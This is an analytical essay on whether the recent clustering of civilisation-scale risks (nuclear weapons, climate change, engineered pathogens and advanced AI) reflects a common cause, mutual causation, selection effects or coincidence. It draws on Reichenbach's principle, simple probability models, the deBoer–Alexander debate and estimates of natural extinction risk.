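# Is the timing of AI's emergence alongside other civilisation-scale risks systematic?

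## What is arriving together, and what would make it systematic?

A civilisation-scale risk is a danger that could kill or permanently cripple much of humanity. For nearly all of the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, dangers of that size came only from natural causes such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and disease. On 16 July 1945, the United States set off the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert. In the eighty or so years since, people have burned enough coal, oil and gas to warm the planet, learned to rewrite the genomes of viruses, and built general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how near humanity is to catastrophe, to 85 seconds to midnight. PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026) lists these same four dangers among the Bulletin's reasons: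 nuclear war, climate change, misuse of biotechnology and poorly controlled AI.

The timing is systematic if something links these dangers, so that a world where one appears is more likely to see the others appear at around the same time. It is coincidental if four largely separate histories reached their dangerous stage in the same period. The dates might also seem close because of how people choose examples, in which case the pattern would be little evidence about the dangers. Choosing between these explanations requires a list of dangers and a date for each, and both are less settled than they first seem.

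### Two ways of drawing up the list

Many discussions start from a list like the one in *Planet in Peril* (Bess, 2022), which covers fossil fuels, nuclear technology, synthetic biology (the construction of new life forms) and AI. Bess, a historian, grants that these technologies come from very different areas of science, but argues that all four are powerful, hard to control and capable of runaway exponential growth. Neutrons split atoms that release more neutrons, microbes copy themselves, and software might one day improve itself repeatedly. Fossil fuels fit this description worst, as he more or less concedes, and for them he has to rely on the exponential growth of energy use over history rather than on how coal burns.

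Bess includes only dangers that could plausibly kill a great many people within a century and that people can reduce. He leaves out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they strike so rarely and people could do little to stop them. He also leaves out runaway nanomachines and black holes from particle colliders, which experts have judged wildly improbable or impossible. His test is sensible for a book about remedies, but most of the dangers that pass it are recent and human-made. Other lists are broader. RAND (2024), working under a US law on global catastrophic risk, included asteroids and supervolcanoes among the six threats it assessed, and the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) also has a chapter on asteroids.

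In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020), a philosopher at Oxford, argues that human power crossed a threshold with the first atomic explosion, after which humanity posed a greater threat to itself than nature did. He calls the period since then the Precipice. His concern is narrower than Bess's because he counts only existential risks, those that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, for instance through extinction or a collapse with no recovery. His best guess, which he offers as rough and open to revision, is that this risk was about one in a hundred over the twentieth century and is about one in six over the twenty-first. He expects it to keep rising if power keeps outgrowing wisdom. He thinks the period must be short because, at one in six per century, the chance of lasting ten centuries is only about 16 per cent, so humanity will either reduce the risk or not survive.

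The idea is older than Ord's book. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" and imagined a progression that might occur on many worlds, in which intelligence evolves, discovers the laws of nature, and very soon afterwards has the means to destroy itself. Some civilisations survive and others perish. If many planets would pass through the same stage, then the dangers arrive together for general reasons, and the particular events of the 1940s matter rather little. But Sagan was speculating, and we know of no other civilisation against which to test the idea.

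### When each danger arrived

An arrival date is the date when a danger first becomes physically possible for some human actor. Even under this definition, one can defend two or three dates for each of the four dangers.

| Danger | Early date | Middle date | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945: first atomic test | 1952: first US thermonuclear test | |
| Human-driven climate change | c. 1800: fossil-fuel technology takes hold | c. 1850: large-scale use of coal | c. 1950: steep postwar rise in energy use |
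| Engineered pathogens | 1973: first gene splicing in bacteria | 2012: papers on bird flu altered to spread through the air | 2020s: AI models that design working viruses |
| Advanced AI | 1956: Dartmouth workshop, which founded the field | 2012: breakthrough of deep neural networks | 2020s: general-purpose models |

The nuclear dates are the firmest, though it is debatable when the risk became civilisation-scale. In 1945 the United States had material for only a few atomic bombs, too few to cripple humanity. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* puts the first US thermonuclear test in October 1952, and Ord points out that a single bomb of that type held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War. One could argue for an even later date, when the superpowers had built such weapons in large numbers.

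Climate change has no single starting event like the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. Bess traces fossil-fuel technology to the early 1800s, mass use of coal to the middle of that century, and a sharp rise in energy consumption to the decades after 1945. World energy use grew by as much between 2000 and 2010 as it had between 1910 and 1960. The postwar date probably fits the definition best, because if the world had kept burning coal at the 1850 rate, it would have warmed only slowly and slightly.

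For engineered pathogens, 1973 is when the technique began, but nobody could yet have used it to build a pandemic virus. The 2012 papers mark a better starting date, because they reported that two laboratories had altered bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Secret state weapons programmes may have reached a dangerous capability earlier, and outsiders would not necessarily know. The late date is based on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), which reports that AI models trained on genomes can now design new, working viruses.

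AI is the hardest of these risks to assign a date. The Dartmouth workshop of 1956 gave the field its name and a research programme, but did not produce a dangerous machine. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present boom. The strict definition puts AI's arrival in the 2020s or later. In 2022, Bess saw no existential danger from AI yet and placed the serious trouble "three to five decades out". His book appeared just before ChatGPT, and many forecasters have since moved their dates much closer.

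The width of the cluster depends on which date is chosen for each danger. If 2025 stands for "the 2020s", the tightest choice (1950, 1952, 1956, 1973) gives 23 years and the loosest, from 1800 to 2025, gives 225. Both are inconsistent, because they date different dangers by different standards. The 23-year version, for example, counts AI from a summer workshop but nuclear weapons from the hydrogen bomb. Dating every danger from the first appearance of its technology gives 1800, 1945, 1956 and 1973, a spread of 173 years. Dating each from when it gained the power to cripple civilisation gives roughly 1950, 1952, 2025 and 2025, a spread of 75 years. Bess's forecast for AI would stretch that 75-year spread to between 102 and 122 years.

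Leaving out climate change shortens the 173-year span to 28 years, but the 75-year span only to 73. So the claim that the dangers arrived "within a lifetime" depends on how arrival is defined, and the definition matters a lot for climate change in particular.

How unlikely these widths would be by chance depends on the period we compare them with. All of them are tiny beside 300,000 years, of which even 225 years is less than a thousandth. But Stone Age people could not have built a reactor or a genome model, and a spread of 75 years looks much less remarkable against the two centuries or so since industrialisation.

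### Possible, noticed, harmful

People often confuse the date when a danger became possible with the date when somebody noticed it or the date when it did damage. These dates can be decades apart, in either order.

People noticed the risk of nuclear winter only after it had become possible. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities rises above the clouds, darkens the sky for years and ruins harvests around the world. This became possible at some point while the superpowers' arsenals were growing, but Ord writes that attention shifted to it in the 1980s, after earlier worries had centred on fallout and the ozone layer. Warnings about mirror life, meaning cells made of molecules that are mirror images of the ones in known organisms, have come before anyone has made such a cell. In late 2024, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts, 38 scientists from nine countries warned that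 these cells might escape both predators and immune systems and spread unchecked. Other suspected dangers turn out to be impossible. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and colleagues showed by calculation that it could not.

The dates when dangers are noticed can therefore bunch for reasons unrelated to the dangers themselves, as the Doomsday Clock illustrates. When the Clock first appeared, in 1947, it represented only nuclear danger, and the University of Notre Dame (2023) remarks that there was then no need to ask whether it measured closeness to nuclear annihilation or to self-destruction by any technology. The Bulletin's board settled on the broader meaning in 2007. *Data Points, April 2007* (Benios, 2007) records that the board first took climate change into account that January, and according to Hanes, on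 the History website, the same change brought in technologies such as synthetic biology. Someone who read arrival dates off the Clock would conclude that climate change and synthetic biology both arrived in 2007, but that was only the year the board broadened what the Clock covers.

The dates when these risks caused harm are no better as evidence, because there are hardly any. Atomic bombs destroyed two cities in August 1945, but no nuclear war has crippled civilisation. Climate change does its damage gradually and with a delay. Engineered pathogens and AI have not yet done civilisation-scale harm. Any clustering worth explaining therefore has to be in the risks' arrival dates.

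### Four explanations

Discussions of this kind of question usually start with Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science. Hofer-Szabó, in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, quotes his principle: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause". In Reichenbach's example, both lamps in a room go out at once, and we look for a blown fuse even though both bulbs could have failed at the same moment.

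The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the more careful version in terms of probabilities. Two events A and B are positively correlated when the chance of both exceeds the product of their separate chances: p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B). On Reichenbach's principle, when two events are correlated, either A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. The first two options correspond to mutual causation and the third to a common cause.

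A common cause is an earlier factor that raises the chance of two or more dangers, which would explain why they appear together. If such a factor exists, the dangers should all arrive after it took hold, and their dates should cluster around the time it rose fastest. In *Facing Global Risks with Honest Hope* (2024), the Accelerator for Systemic Risk Assessment (ASRA) argues that today's overlapping crises are more than a "perfect storm" of coincidences and have shared roots in the Great Acceleration, the surge in economic and technological activity since the middle of the twentieth century. That cause looks too late for the four dangers here, because the Trinity test came before the postwar boom and mass coal use began about a century before it. Any common cause of all four must therefore be older.

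Mutual causation means that one danger hastens or worsens another without a shared earlier cause. If it explains the timing, the dangers should appear in sequence, with a specific link accounting for the lag between one and the next. AI models that design viruses would be such a link if they let someone make a pathogen that nobody could have made without them.

A selection effect is a pattern caused by how people picked the cases or by who is in a position to observe them. If one explains why these risks appear close together in time, the closeness should weaken or disappear once someone lists the risks by a rule that does not favour recent dangers and allows for the observer's own position in time.

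Finally, the timing could be a historical accident, in which largely unrelated events set dates that could easily have been different but happened to fall close together. If so, each date should have its own local history, and the gaps between dates should look like those produced by chance.

More than one of these four explanations can be true. A selection effect concerns how the list was chosen, while the other three concern the events on it, so it is compatible with any of them. Those three can also each explain part of the timing. Industrial growth might explain why nuclear weapons came in the twentieth century rather than the twelfth, and the Second World War why they came in 1945 rather than 1960. Ord describes nuclear weapons as the product of an unpredictable breakthrough and climate change as the continuation of a centuries-long scaling-up of old technologies. A common cause could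 lie behind both and still determine the date of one much more precisely than the other.

In principle, we can distinguish a common cause from mutual causation. If two effects are linked only by a common cause, then once we know whether that cause is present, learning about one effect should not change the probability of the other. Reichenbach described this by saying that the cause "screens off" the effects from each other. Suppose economic growth were the only link between nuclear weapons and AI. Then, among societies at the same level of growth, those with nuclear weapons would be no more likely to develop AI than those without. If they were more likely, there would have to be a direct effect or a second common cause. This test is hard to apply to modern societies because they borrow so much technology from one another that they hardly count as separate cases.

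This shortage of cases is a serious limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe whose two leading actors sometimes fall ill on the same night. Suppose they eat tainted food on 10 per cent of nights, and each falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others. Both are then ill on 7.3 per cent of nights, compared with 2.9 per cent if the illnesses were independent. Over a long season, this correlation would be evidence of a shared cause. But on any single night when both are ill, the chance that they ate tainted food is about 88 per cent, so roughly one such night in eight is a coincidence. Human history gives us only one case, equivalent to a single night, and nobody knows the probabilities.

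The fact that the underlying trends all point upwards doesn't settle much either. The philosopher Elliott Sober noted that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries, so when one is high, the other tends to be high too. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, quotes Sober's view that this leads nobody to look for a common cause, since each can rise for its own reasons. Carbon emissions and computing power have both risen since 1950, but that alone is little evidence that their growth is connected.

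### What turns on the answer

If a common cause explains the timing of the four risks, governments could in principle lower several at once by acting on that cause. The same cause would presumably also produce dangers that nobody has listed yet. Ord similarly thinks that, without serious efforts at safety, risk will increase with each century of continued technological progress. If the timing is a coincidence, it gives no reason to expect a fifth danger soon, and each of the four needs its own remedy, such as arms control for nuclear weapons and clean energy for climate change.

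Mutual causation falls in between. It would make the links between the risks the best place to intervene, for instance by restricting AI tools that help design pathogens. It can also give reason to expect new dangers. Bess quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects nanotechnology to end the threat of engineered viruses but create a worse one, which AI will then end and replace with another. Bess rejects the idea that this sequence is inevitable. He blames international competition for the failure to control all four technologies, and he proposes stronger global governance, built up over more than a century.

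Some of the case for shared remedies holds whether or not the timing is systematic. *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos* reproduces RAND's finding that the rate of technological change and the maturity of global governance are among the factors that drive changes in the six risks RAND studied. Such factors can make a danger grow over the next decade even if they had no part in when it arose. Similarly, *Hazards with escalation potential*, a report from the United Nations disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), recommends that governments focus on what the worst hazards have in common, such as the ability to strike several systems at once and overwhelm the usual emergency response. That advice would hold even if the hazards had no historical connection.

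Whether these risks share a cause matters most for costly measures that only a common cause could justify, such as slowing technological or economic growth in general. If growth is the source of the dangers, more will follow unless it is slowed. But if growth is not the source, slowing it would sacrifice a great deal of prosperity, and possibly some defences against asteroids and disease, for very little safety.

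## How unlikely is the clustering if each danger arrived independently?

To call a coincidence improbable, one needs a model of chance. The simplest model treats each danger's arrival date as a random draw from some span of time, with every year equally likely and no date affecting any other. Let n be the number of dangers, and let r be the length of a window of time as a fraction of the whole span. The probability that all n dates fall inside some window of that length is

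n·r^(n−1) − (n−1)·r^n

The formula adds the probabilities of two cases, which differ in when the first danger arrives. In the first case, it arrives early enough that a full window still fits before the span ends. Any of the n dangers could be the first, the chance that it arrives this early is 1−r, and each of the other n−1 must then land in the window that follows, with probability r apiece. This case contributes n(1−r)·r^(n−1). In the second case, the first danger arrives in the last stretch of length r, so all the later ones do too, which adds r^n.

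If four dangers arrive independently, each equally likely to arrive at any time in a given period, the probability that all four fall within a window covering a fraction r of that period is 4r³ − 3r⁴. The window used here is 80 years, about the time from the Trinity test to the present. Over the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, r is 0.00027 and the probability is about 8 in 100 billion. Over the last 10,000 years, roughly the age of farming, it is about 2 in a million. Over the 250 years since industrialisation began, r is 0.32 and the probability is about 10 per cent.

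So the clustering of the same four dates is either extremely unlikely or mildly surprising, depending on the span. The very low probabilities come from a model that assumes the dates are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in the span. They count against the two assumptions together without showing which is wrong. The even spread is the obvious problem here, since it implies that somebody was as likely to build a hydrogen bomb in 150,000 BC as in 1952, which hardly anyone believes.

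### Special times and the calendar

Some people do reason from the full span of human existence, though, at least about the future. Freddie deBoer's 2024 essay *The Temporal Copernican Principle* responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to transform the world soon. DeBoer took our species to be 250,000 years old, allowed it another 50,000, and asked how likely it was that the most important period in all that time would overlap with Harari's life of perhaps 100 years. He put such a life at 0.33 per cent of human existence. (The correct figure is 0.033 per cent, which strengthens his case.) He modelled his argument on the Copernican principle in cosmology, which holds that humans have no privileged place in the universe. He wants the same modesty about time, and extreme scepticism towards anyone who claims to live at a turning point.

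He has two supporting arguments. He thinks people overrate their own era because they experience everything from inside it. He also denies that technology is advancing unusually fast. In his view, growth slowed sharply about fifty years ago, and the electricity, sanitation and germ theory of roughly 1830 to 1970 changed human life far more than the iPhone has. He grants that special times can occur, but says that the claim to be living in one needs extraordinary evidence.

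His target was a single turning point, mostly the one that AI enthusiasts predict, and he did not discuss four dangers arriving together. But his assumption about timing gives odds of 8 in 100 billion for that clustering, and the dangers arrived together anyway. A commenter on the post argued similarly that although plane crashes are very rare per flight, that is little comfort to a passenger who has just watched a wing come off. The commenter compared the spread of nuclear weapons to the loss of the wing.

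Scott Alexander, whom deBoer had criticised by name, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. His central argument, which he calls loosely based on one of Ord's, is that different kinds of event are distributed differently over time. Asteroids strike at an even rate over calendar time, so the chance that the largest strike in human history falls within a given 100-year life really is about 0.03 per cent. Great playwrights appear in proportion to the number of people, and about 7 per cent of all the humans who ever lived are alive today. Inventions appear in proportion to technical and economic progress, and Alexander thinks this is the right measure for nuclear weapons and global warming.

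### Births and output in place of years

The same formula works for Alexander's second and third measures if r is instead the share of human births, or of economic progress, that falls in the recent period.

*How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, from the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a US demographic research organisation, is the usual source for births. It estimates that 117.0 billion people had been born by 2022 and 107.9 billion by 1950, so 7.8 per cent of all births came after 1950. Starting in 1945 would add a fraction of a percentage point. The total depends on a guess about unrecorded birth rates. PRB assumes that life expectancy was about ten years for most of history, which would require about 80 births a year per thousand people for the species to survive.

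That assumption looks too pessimistic. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) reports no scholarly evidence of a stable population with lives that short, and uses 24 years for farming societies. This lowers the total to about 66 billion (plausible range 54 to 83 billion) and raises the share born since 1950 to nearly 15 per cent. An AI model supplied rough guesses for Stone Age populations, but those populations were so small that they barely affect the total. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives an intermediate figure of slightly more than 93 billion.

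For the economy, Alexander measures growth in yearly output, not cumulative output. World GDP was about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born and is about $120 trillion now, so about 66 per cent of its historical rise has happened in deBoer's lifetime. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, the share is about 20 per cent. Alexander prefers the logarithmic scale because a larger absolute gain can be less important. In his example, the Agricultural Revolution raises a harvest from 10 bushels to 100, and a new tractor raises one from 10,000 to 10,100. The tractor adds more bushels but is clearly the less important invention. To address the complaint that progress has slowed, he also does the calculation for total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and gets 35 per cent in absolute terms and 15 per cent in logs. He read both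 figures off a paper by eye.

| What the dates are spread over | Recent share (r) | Chance that all four fall within a stretch that size |
|---|---|---|
| Births since 1950, out of 117 billion (PRB) | 7.8% | 0.2% |
| Births since 1950, out of 93 billion (Scientific American) | 10.3% | 0.4% |
| Births since 1950, out of 66 billion (Random Lives) | 14.6% | 1.1% |
| Log productivity growth, deBoer's lifetime (Astral Codex Ten) | 15% | 1.2% |
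| Log GDP growth, deBoer's lifetime (Astral Codex Ten) | 20% | 2.7% |
| Absolute productivity growth, deBoer's lifetime (Astral Codex Ten) | 35% | 13% |
| Absolute GDP growth, deBoer's lifetime (Astral Codex Ten) | 66% | 58% |

The economic rows understate both the share of growth and the probability of clustering, because they start around 1980 rather than in 1945. If the world economy also tripled between 1945 and deBoer's birth, the logarithmic share of GDP growth since 1945 would be 40 per cent and the probability about 18 per cent. In absolute terms, the share would be 89 per cent and the probability 94 per cent, so the clustering would need no explanation.

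Suppose we measure the time between dangers in births instead of years. By PRB's figures, about 9.0 billion people were born before 8000 BC, almost as many as since 1950. Four dangers scattered across 180,000 years of the Stone Age would therefore count as about as tight a cluster as ours. This measure is right if every person born has the same small chance of bringing about a new danger, but a hunter-gatherer plainly did not have the same chance as a physicist at Los Alamos.

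### How far the reply succeeds

Alexander is right on the main point. No one should expect human inventions to fall evenly across calendar time, and without that assumption deBoer's 0.33 per cent has no bearing on weapons or computers. The slowdown in growth that deBoer describes does not change this. Alexander's lowest share, the 15 per cent for log productivity, already includes a slowdown and is still hundreds of times larger than 0.033 per cent.

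Alexander's historical checks are weaker. The first is that humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The second is that the present climate shock is the biggest in 300,000 years. The nuclear check holds up well, since nobody could have destroyed humanity much earlier, but the climate check does not. In a mailing-list reply to the Astral Codex Ten post, a reader named Russell Standish argued that ice had repeatedly buried large parts of the planet during those 300,000 years, and that present warming is exceptional only against the last 10,000 or so. Alexander partly concedes this in a footnote, where he claims only that it is the biggest shock of the past few millennia. Standish also remarked that technical progress depends on population, so the second and third measures overlap.

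Alexander acknowledges that the numbers he derives from his shares are loose. He settles on a 15 per cent chance that the most exciting advance in history so far falls within deBoer's lifetime. He then doubles this to about 30 per cent for a future upheaval on the scale of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, because two such upheavals have already happened. This applies a share of past progress to a future whose rate of progress nobody knows. He openly distrusts his figure of about 7 per cent for an apocalypse within a lifetime.

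None of this answers deBoer's remark about bias. If people exaggerate the importance of their own time, they will also tend to exaggerate the number and size of its dangers, and a better prior doesn't correct that. Alexander responds that evidence quickly overrides priors. Someone has only a 0.05 per cent chance of being born in Los Angeles, but seeing the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should convince them that they were. This argument works when the evidence is as plain as a hydrogen bomb, but much less well for AI, where the two men disagree about what the evidence shows. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes a later offer from deBoer to bet Alexander that the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029, judged by indicators such as unemployment and GDP. That bet seems a better way to settle their disagreement than counting years or births.

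### Independent of what?

The high figures at the bottom of the table don't show that the clustering is a coincidence. If arrival dates fall evenly across economic growth, a surge of growth makes all four dangers more likely at once, so growth is their common cause. The formula then tests only whether the dates cluster more tightly than growth alone would make them. Limiting the span to the last 250 years has a similar effect, because it assumes that industry had to come first. Each step down the table makes the cluster less surprising by building more of the explanation into the measure. Whether growth deserves that role depends on evidence about how it produces dangers, which these calculations don't include.

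Reichenbach required a common cause to screen off its effects from each other, which means they must be statistically independent both when the cause is present and when it is absent. Growth comes in degrees, so its effects would have to be independent at every level of growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that splitting such a cause into just two classes is generally not enough. If rich societies with nuclear weapons also tended to be ahead in AI, the reason might be that some rich societies are richer than others.

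Nobody can measure such a correlation with only one industrial civilisation to study, but things can share an origin without being correlated. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, British fish and chips and Japanese tempura both seem to descend from a dish of thirteenth-century Moorish Iberia, which Sephardic refugees took to Britain and Portuguese traders took to Japan. Historians trace that descent through records of who carried the recipe where, without computing a probability, and Reichenbach's principle does not apply. The four dangers may be similar. If they are, researchers can use the dates only to decide where to look, and the evidence for a common cause will come from following people, money and ideas from one technology to the next.

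### Venice, bread and rising trends

Sober's objection bears more directly on the dates. As San Pedro describes it, Sober gives illustrative figures for eight years in which the sea level in Venice rises from 22 to 31 and the price of bread in Britain rises from 4 to 20. Each is above its own average in only the last four years, so both are high together in half the years. If they were independent, this would happen in a quarter of the years. They are therefore correlated by Reichenbach's definition, which makes the pair a counterexample to his principle.

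Philosophers have tried to defend the principle in several ways. Kevin Hoover argued that the match is only an association in the sample and does not reflect a real correlation in the underlying probabilities. One reason to think so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this year's sea level largely determines next year's, so eight readings are not eight independent draws. But the same reasoning would disqualify many ordinary cases, including Reichenbach's own theatre troupe, since an actor who is ill today is likely to be ill tomorrow. Daniel Steel accepted that the correlation is real and traced it to the mixing of data from different periods, which does not refute Sober's counterexample. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems with both main defences and proposes a revised principle.

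San Pedro instead argues that the fact that a year falls in the later half of the period screens off the sea level from the bread price, even though lateness doesn't cause anything. He also cites a proof by Gábor Hofer-Szabó and colleagues that one can enlarge a classical probability model to include a formal common cause for any finite set of correlations. It is therefore easy to find something that screens off a correlation, but hard to show that it stands for something physical that could have produced both effects.

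Technical knowledge is rarely lost once gained, so by Sober's reasoning the fact that every human-made danger is recent is, on its own, only weak evidence of a shared source. But while rising trends explain why all four dangers are with us now, they don't explain why all four emerged within a century or so of one another. Trends that rise for unrelated reasons could become dangerous a thousand years apart. Sober also rejected a common cause in his example because it is implausible "given the rest of what we believe". Nobody knows of a mechanism that connects sea levels in Venice to bread prices in Britain, but it is easy to suggest mechanisms that connect rich industrial economies to expensive, science-heavy technologies, and people can check them.

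A common remedy for misleading trends is to compare changes instead of levels. In Sober's figures, the correlation between sea level and bread price is 0.99, but the correlation between their year-to-year changes is only about 0.47, and seven changes are too few to support a firm conclusion. The equivalent test for the dangers is whether spurts in nuclear physics, energy use, genetics and computing came in the same years. Four arrival dates can't show this, but long records of research spending or publications might.

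### Four dates, chosen afterwards

The figure of 10 per cent for the industrial era is about the fairest available, but it is sensitive to two assumptions. The more important is how the dangers are dated. If each is dated from when it could cripple civilisation, the spread is 75 years, and the chance of a cluster that tight in a 250-year era is about 8 per cent. If each is dated from the first appearance of its technology, the spread is 173 years and the chance is 64 per cent. The two extremes, which date the dangers inconsistently, are spreads of 23 and 225 years, with chances of 0.3 and 95 per cent. The length of the industrial era matters less. For the 80-year window, the chance is 6 per cent if the era is 300 years long and 18 per cent if it is 200.

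Four is also a very small number of cases. If climate change is too gradual to have an arrival date, only three dangers remain, and the chance that all three arrive within 80 years of each other in a 250-year period is 24 per cent. Over 10,000 years, dropping one danger makes such clustering almost a hundred times more likely.

People noticed the clustering before they settled on the list of dangers and the 80-year window. If someone considered five candidate dangers from the industrial era and reported the four that lay closest together, the chance of finding four within 80 years would be 31 per cent instead of 10. With six candidates it would be 57 per cent, and with seven 83 per cent. Nobody knows how many candidates people passed over, so the size of the correction is unknown, but it always makes the cluster less remarkable.

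Even if the list and the window are taken at face value, 10 per cent is the chance of so tight a cluster if the dangers were independent, not the chance that they were independent. San Pedro notes that Sober would replace Reichenbach's principle with a comparison of how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. The observed dates can be at most ten times as probable under a common cause as under independence, and only if that cause guaranteed a cluster within 80 years. Someone who began by giving such a cause even odds would end at about 91 per cent, and someone who began at 5 per cent would end at about 34 per cent. A realistic common cause would not guarantee such a cluster. If it produced one only half the time, the dates would be five times as probable as under independence, and the person who began at 5 per cent would end at about 21 per cent.

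## Could the clustering be an effect of where we stand and what we list?

The people who listed the four dangers were living among them, which may have distorted the list. They may have named the worries of their own day and forgotten older ones, or overrated the importance of their own period. Lethal technologies might also always look new, because nobody survives long after they are invented. A few philosophers would add that we may be living in a simulation, since someone in the future might choose to simulate an eventful century.

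### Alarms that faded

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* by forecasting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. A list of civilisation-scale risks from that year would probably have had famine near the top. Hunger continued, but no famine on that scale followed. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a post on the blog Bounded Regret, counts nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century that each killed at least 0.1 per cent of humanity. It counts only one in the second half, the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which ended seven years before Ehrlich's book appeared.

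Self-replicating nanotechnology was a prominent worry around 2000. That April, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that microscopic machines able to copy themselves might run out of control and destroy the living world. Ten years later, *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) still listed nanotechnology alongside nuclear war, biological accidents and AI as a human-made threat to the species. In 2022, Bess left runaway nanomachines out.

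In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill gives more examples of things he thinks people judged more dangerous than they were, including nuclear power, genetically modified organisms, trains, bicycles and the manure from horse-drawn carts. But most of these fears were not about the end of civilisation, so they are evidence that people overestimate the dangers of new technology, and only weak evidence that people imagine dangers on the scale of nuclear war.

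Putting the faded alarms back on the list would make the cluster denser, because overpopulation and nanotechnology became worries in the same postwar decades that produced the hydrogen bomb and gene splicing. But they also show that a danger can look well established and then drop off the list, as AI or engineered pathogens might yet do. If one of them did, the chance of an 80-year cluster arising by coincidence in the industrial era would rise from 10 to 24 per cent. If both did, it would rise to 54 per cent, and the cluster would need no explanation beyond chance.

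The two alarms also faded for different reasons. Ehrlich's forecast probably failed in part because people learned to grow and store much more food, so the danger may have been real when he described it. The nanomachines, by contrast, never became a danger that anyone had to stop.

### Older dangers and the natural background

People may also forget dangers that were real. The Bounded Regret post lists 85 events that each killed at least 0.1 per cent of humanity, and 76 of them were wars, famines or epidemics. Recorded catastrophes in every category become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Better technology should have made famines rarer, so gaps in the older records probably explain much of the rise.

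A list of dangers chosen by how many people they had killed would consist of war, famine and disease, none of which is new. It would show no cluster of arrival dates, and the decades since about 1960 would look unusually calm. Based on the pattern since 1500, an event that kills a tenth of humanity happens about once every 500 years. So the clustering appears only among the dangers that people have created, and a sceptic could say that the world was already just as dangerous before them.

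For extinction, at least, the sceptic is probably wrong. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how large the natural risk could be, given that humanity has survived so far. It assumes a constant extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and identifies the values of μ that would make our survival very improbable. If the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, a species would have a one-in-ten chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would be about one in a million. The method covers every natural danger, including undiscovered ones.

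| Record of survival | Yearly risk that gives a 1-in-10 chance of this record | Yearly risk that gives a 1-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 315,000 years (oldest *Homo sapiens* fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 200,000 years (cautious age of *Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 80 years (since the first atomic test) | 1 in 35 | 1 in 6 |

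The bottom row applies the same formula to the nuclear age, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not do. It illustrates their warning that no similar guarantee exists for dangers our ancestors never faced. An eighty-year record is so short that it rules out only enormous risks.

Other evidence is consistent with these bounds on natural extinction risk. The typical human-like species in the fossil record lasted about 620,000 years, and mass extinctions have occurred only about once every 30 million years, even on a generous count. Very large volcanic eruptions fit less well, because by one estimate they occur every 17,000 years. But people in South Africa thrived through the most severe eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago.

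Even the most cautious bound, 1 in 14,000 a year, comes to about 0.7 per cent a century. Ord's estimate of one in six for this century is about 24 times higher. The comparison is loose, because his figure covers more than extinction and is a judgement, whereas the bound comes from data. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make their own rough comparison using John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious bound. But the one in a thousand is an assumption, and 1962 was presumably among the worst years.

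A fuller list would therefore add a low and steady natural risk, and the human-made dangers would still all be recent. But these bounds concern only extinction, and plague and famine may once have been as able to cripple a civilisation as some of the dangers on the modern list.

### The most influential time in history

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011, "We live during the hinge of history." MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, defines this as the claim that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live, and argues that it is quite unlikely. He measures the influence of a time by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, rather than investing them for later.

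His case starts from the self-sampling assumption, the principle that before looking at the evidence, you should reason as if you were equally likely to be any of the people in your world. If there are n people, your prior probability of being among the m most influential is m/n, just as a random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of Scotland's 100 funniest people. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. To raise that to 1 in 10, you would need evidence that is about ten million times as likely if you are among them as if you are not. By comparison, a well-run clinical trial with a p-value of 0.05 supplies a factor of about three.

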